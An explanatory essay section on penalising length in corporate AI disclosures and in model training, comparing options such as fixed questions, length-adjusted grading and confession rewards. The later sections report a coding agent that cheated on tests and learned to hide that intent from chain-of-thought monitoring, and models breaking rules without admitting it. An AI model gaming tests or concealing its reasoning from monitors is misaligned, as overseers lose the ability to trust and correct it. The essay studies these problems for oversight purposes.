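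A page limit is more dangerous when a company has no other document for the material that doesn't fit. The company then has to cut something, and a vague rule about content would let it cut the bad news.

Layered disclosure keeps the detail but puts a short summary in front of it. EU prospectus rules introduced in 2017, for example, limit the summary to seven pages and 15 risk factors. However, a company may fill the summary with good news. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the summary to answer fixed questions, such as "Did any outside tester find this model harder to monitor than the last one?", with yes, no or not tested. A blank answer would then be a visible breach, and a false one could be checked against the outside tester's report.

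The questions would need regular updates, and companies could answer them narrowly. This design still has the best chance of reducing burial without causing silence, because it specifies what companies must disclose and where.

Subtracting points for length would be much riskier. Suppose an evaluator scores a card by the STREAM standard and subtracts one point for every ten pages. A 30-page section that earns two points would lose three, so the company would score higher by deleting it. It would be safer to penalise only text that made readers less accurate in a timed test.

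### Do structured formats help readers?

Some direct evidence supports short, structured risk reports. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built RiskRAG, which drafts them by finding risks in the cards of similar models and in records of AI incidents. It ranks each risk by how many uses it affects and whether it has already caused harm, then lists ways to reduce it.

The researchers first asked 50 AI developers to write an email recommending a model for use in hiring. Of these, 74 per cent preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card. The developers rated it higher for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 out of 5 against 3.40) and for ranking them effectively, but did not find its explanations significantly easier to understand.

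In a second study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two models and explained their choices. Independent raters scored developers' and designers' explanations significantly higher when the participants had read RiskRAG reports, but the improvement for media professionals was not significant. People took about as long to decide with either format. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading about the risks, which may be a good sign, since the researchers had picked pairs with no clearly right choice.

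The RiskRAG studies aren't evidence that shortening a system card works, because the ordinary cards had short risk sections, and one participant called theirs "shallow and plain". RiskRAG probably helped by adding relevant risks and ordering them. Its drafts need checking. In an automatic test with the settings closest to those in the studies, only about a fifth of the risks it retrieved matched ones in the original cards, but many of the others were relevant risks missing from those cards.

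*AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) found that a structured form can make disclosures longer and more complete. When 31 academics used one to report how they had used AI in their research, the resulting statements were 127 characters longer on average, and the academics felt no less comfortable about disclosing. The form may have reduced silence by asking about uses that people would otherwise have forgotten. The paper also cites research in which people found information faster, and did better work with it, when it was on a card instead of in a narrative report.

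### Length-adjusted grading for models

Developers can apply penalties to models much more directly than regulators can to companies. One approach is to correct the grading, since graders tend to prefer longer answers. In 2024, Yann Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI grader compares two models' answers:

1. Record which answer the grader prefers for each question, and how much longer one answer is than the other.
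2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the preference from the two AI models, the difficulty of the question and the difference in length.
3. Set the difference in length to zero and calculate how often each model would win.

The correction cut the gap between the win rates of one model's concise and detailed answers from 41 percentage points to 10. It also raised the ranking's correlation with people's votes on a public comparison site from 0.94 to 0.98.

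The correction doesn't distinguish padding from useful caveats. If graders prefer longer answers partly because they include warnings that readers need, the correction also removes some of the credit for those warnings. Other features, such as headings and a confident tone, can still impress graders.

### Length costs in training

A developer can also subtract points for length while training a model. If graders choose padded answers 60 per cent of the time, padding adds 0.41 to an answer's score. With 100 words of padding, a penalty of 0.0041 per word cancels the advantage, and a 30-word caveat then affects the score only through its content. If the developer doubles the penalty, the caveat's length lowers the score by a net 0.12. The model should then keep the caveat only if graders who ignored length would prefer the answer with it more than 53 per cent of the time. A warning that matters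 a great deal to a few users could easily fall below that threshold.

The Chinese AI company Moonshot used a different formula for its Kimi k1.5 reasoning model in 2025. It compared several answers to the same question and gave each correct one a bonus of

0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length).

If three correct answers are 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens long, their bonuses are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. A wrong answer never gets a positive bonus, however short it is. A version trained for short reasoning used an average of 3,272 tokens on a difficult mathematics competition and scored 60.8 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for the version with long reasoning.

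Checking that the final answer is correct works in mathematics, but it doesn't protect caveats, because an answer can be correct without them. Giskard, a French company that tests AI models, reported in 2025 that telling models to be concise made most of them less factually reliable, reducing their resistance to making things up by as much as 20 per cent. One likely reason is that correcting a false assumption in a question takes more words than accepting it. Newer models may be less affected.

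Length penalties can also affect reasoning that monitors rely on. In 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues warned that such penalties might make a chain of thought less representative of how the model reached its answer. The evidence so far is mixed, as the 2026 study of efficient reasoning training found. Developers could reduce the risk by penalizing only the final answer's length, but reasoning would then be slower and more expensive.

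### When a model learns to keep quiet

Models can also respond to penalties with silence. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a coding agent that sometimes cheated on its tests and described its plans in its chain of thought. When they penalised thoughts that revealed an intention to cheat, the agent learned to leave out the intention and kept cheating.

In December 2025, OpenAI researchers trained a model to follow its answer with a separate "confession" about any instructions it had broken. They rewarded the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it could lower the answer's score. Across their tests, the model broke the rules and failed to admit it only 4.4 per cent of the time on average. A confession can't reveal a failure that the model hasn't detected, but an admission is hard to bury when it always appears in the same place.

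### Rewarding what readers learn

A developer could instead reward a model for what readers know after reading its output. In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues trained a small model to write passages that helped a simulated reader assign accurate probabilities to the answers to related questions. The reward was based on the reader's forecasts, scored much as they would be in a timed reader test. The model's passages were about as accurate as those from models trained only for factual accuracy, and they led to better calibrated forecasts.

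Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write mathematical solutions that a weaker model could check. People with limited time were then better at judging whether its solutions were right. Making the solutions easier to check meant giving up some accuracy.

Neither experiment measured buried risks. To measure them, a developer would have to limit how many words or minutes the reader gets and ask about failures that the model had an incentive to play down. The questions would also have to change often, as in reader tests of system cards. Simulated readers are cheap enough to use in training, but the model might learn to write for them rather than for people.

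The options compare as follows:

| Option | What is penalised | Who measures it | Likely evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buried facts doctrine | Placing an important fact where a reasonable reader would miss its meaning | Courts, after someone sues | Mention the fact blandly in the summary |
| Plain-language rule | Jargon, long sentences and repetition | Regulator's staff | Write clearly but at greater length |
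| Page limit | Pages over the limit | Anyone who can count them | Move text elsewhere or omit bad news |
| Fixed questions on the first page | Missing or false answers | Regulator, with help from outside testers | Interpret the questions narrowly |
| Score that subtracts for length | Words or pages | Independent evaluator | Delete unfavourable details |
| Length-adjusted grading | Credit earned by length alone | Whoever runs the test | Impress graders with style |
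| Length cost in training | Words or tokens | Developer | Drop caveats or compress reasoning |
| Separate reward for confessions | Failures the model doesn't admit | AI grader, checked by the developer | Admit only minor failures |
| Reward for readers' knowledge | Readers' mistaken beliefs | People or simulated readers | Write only for the expected questions |
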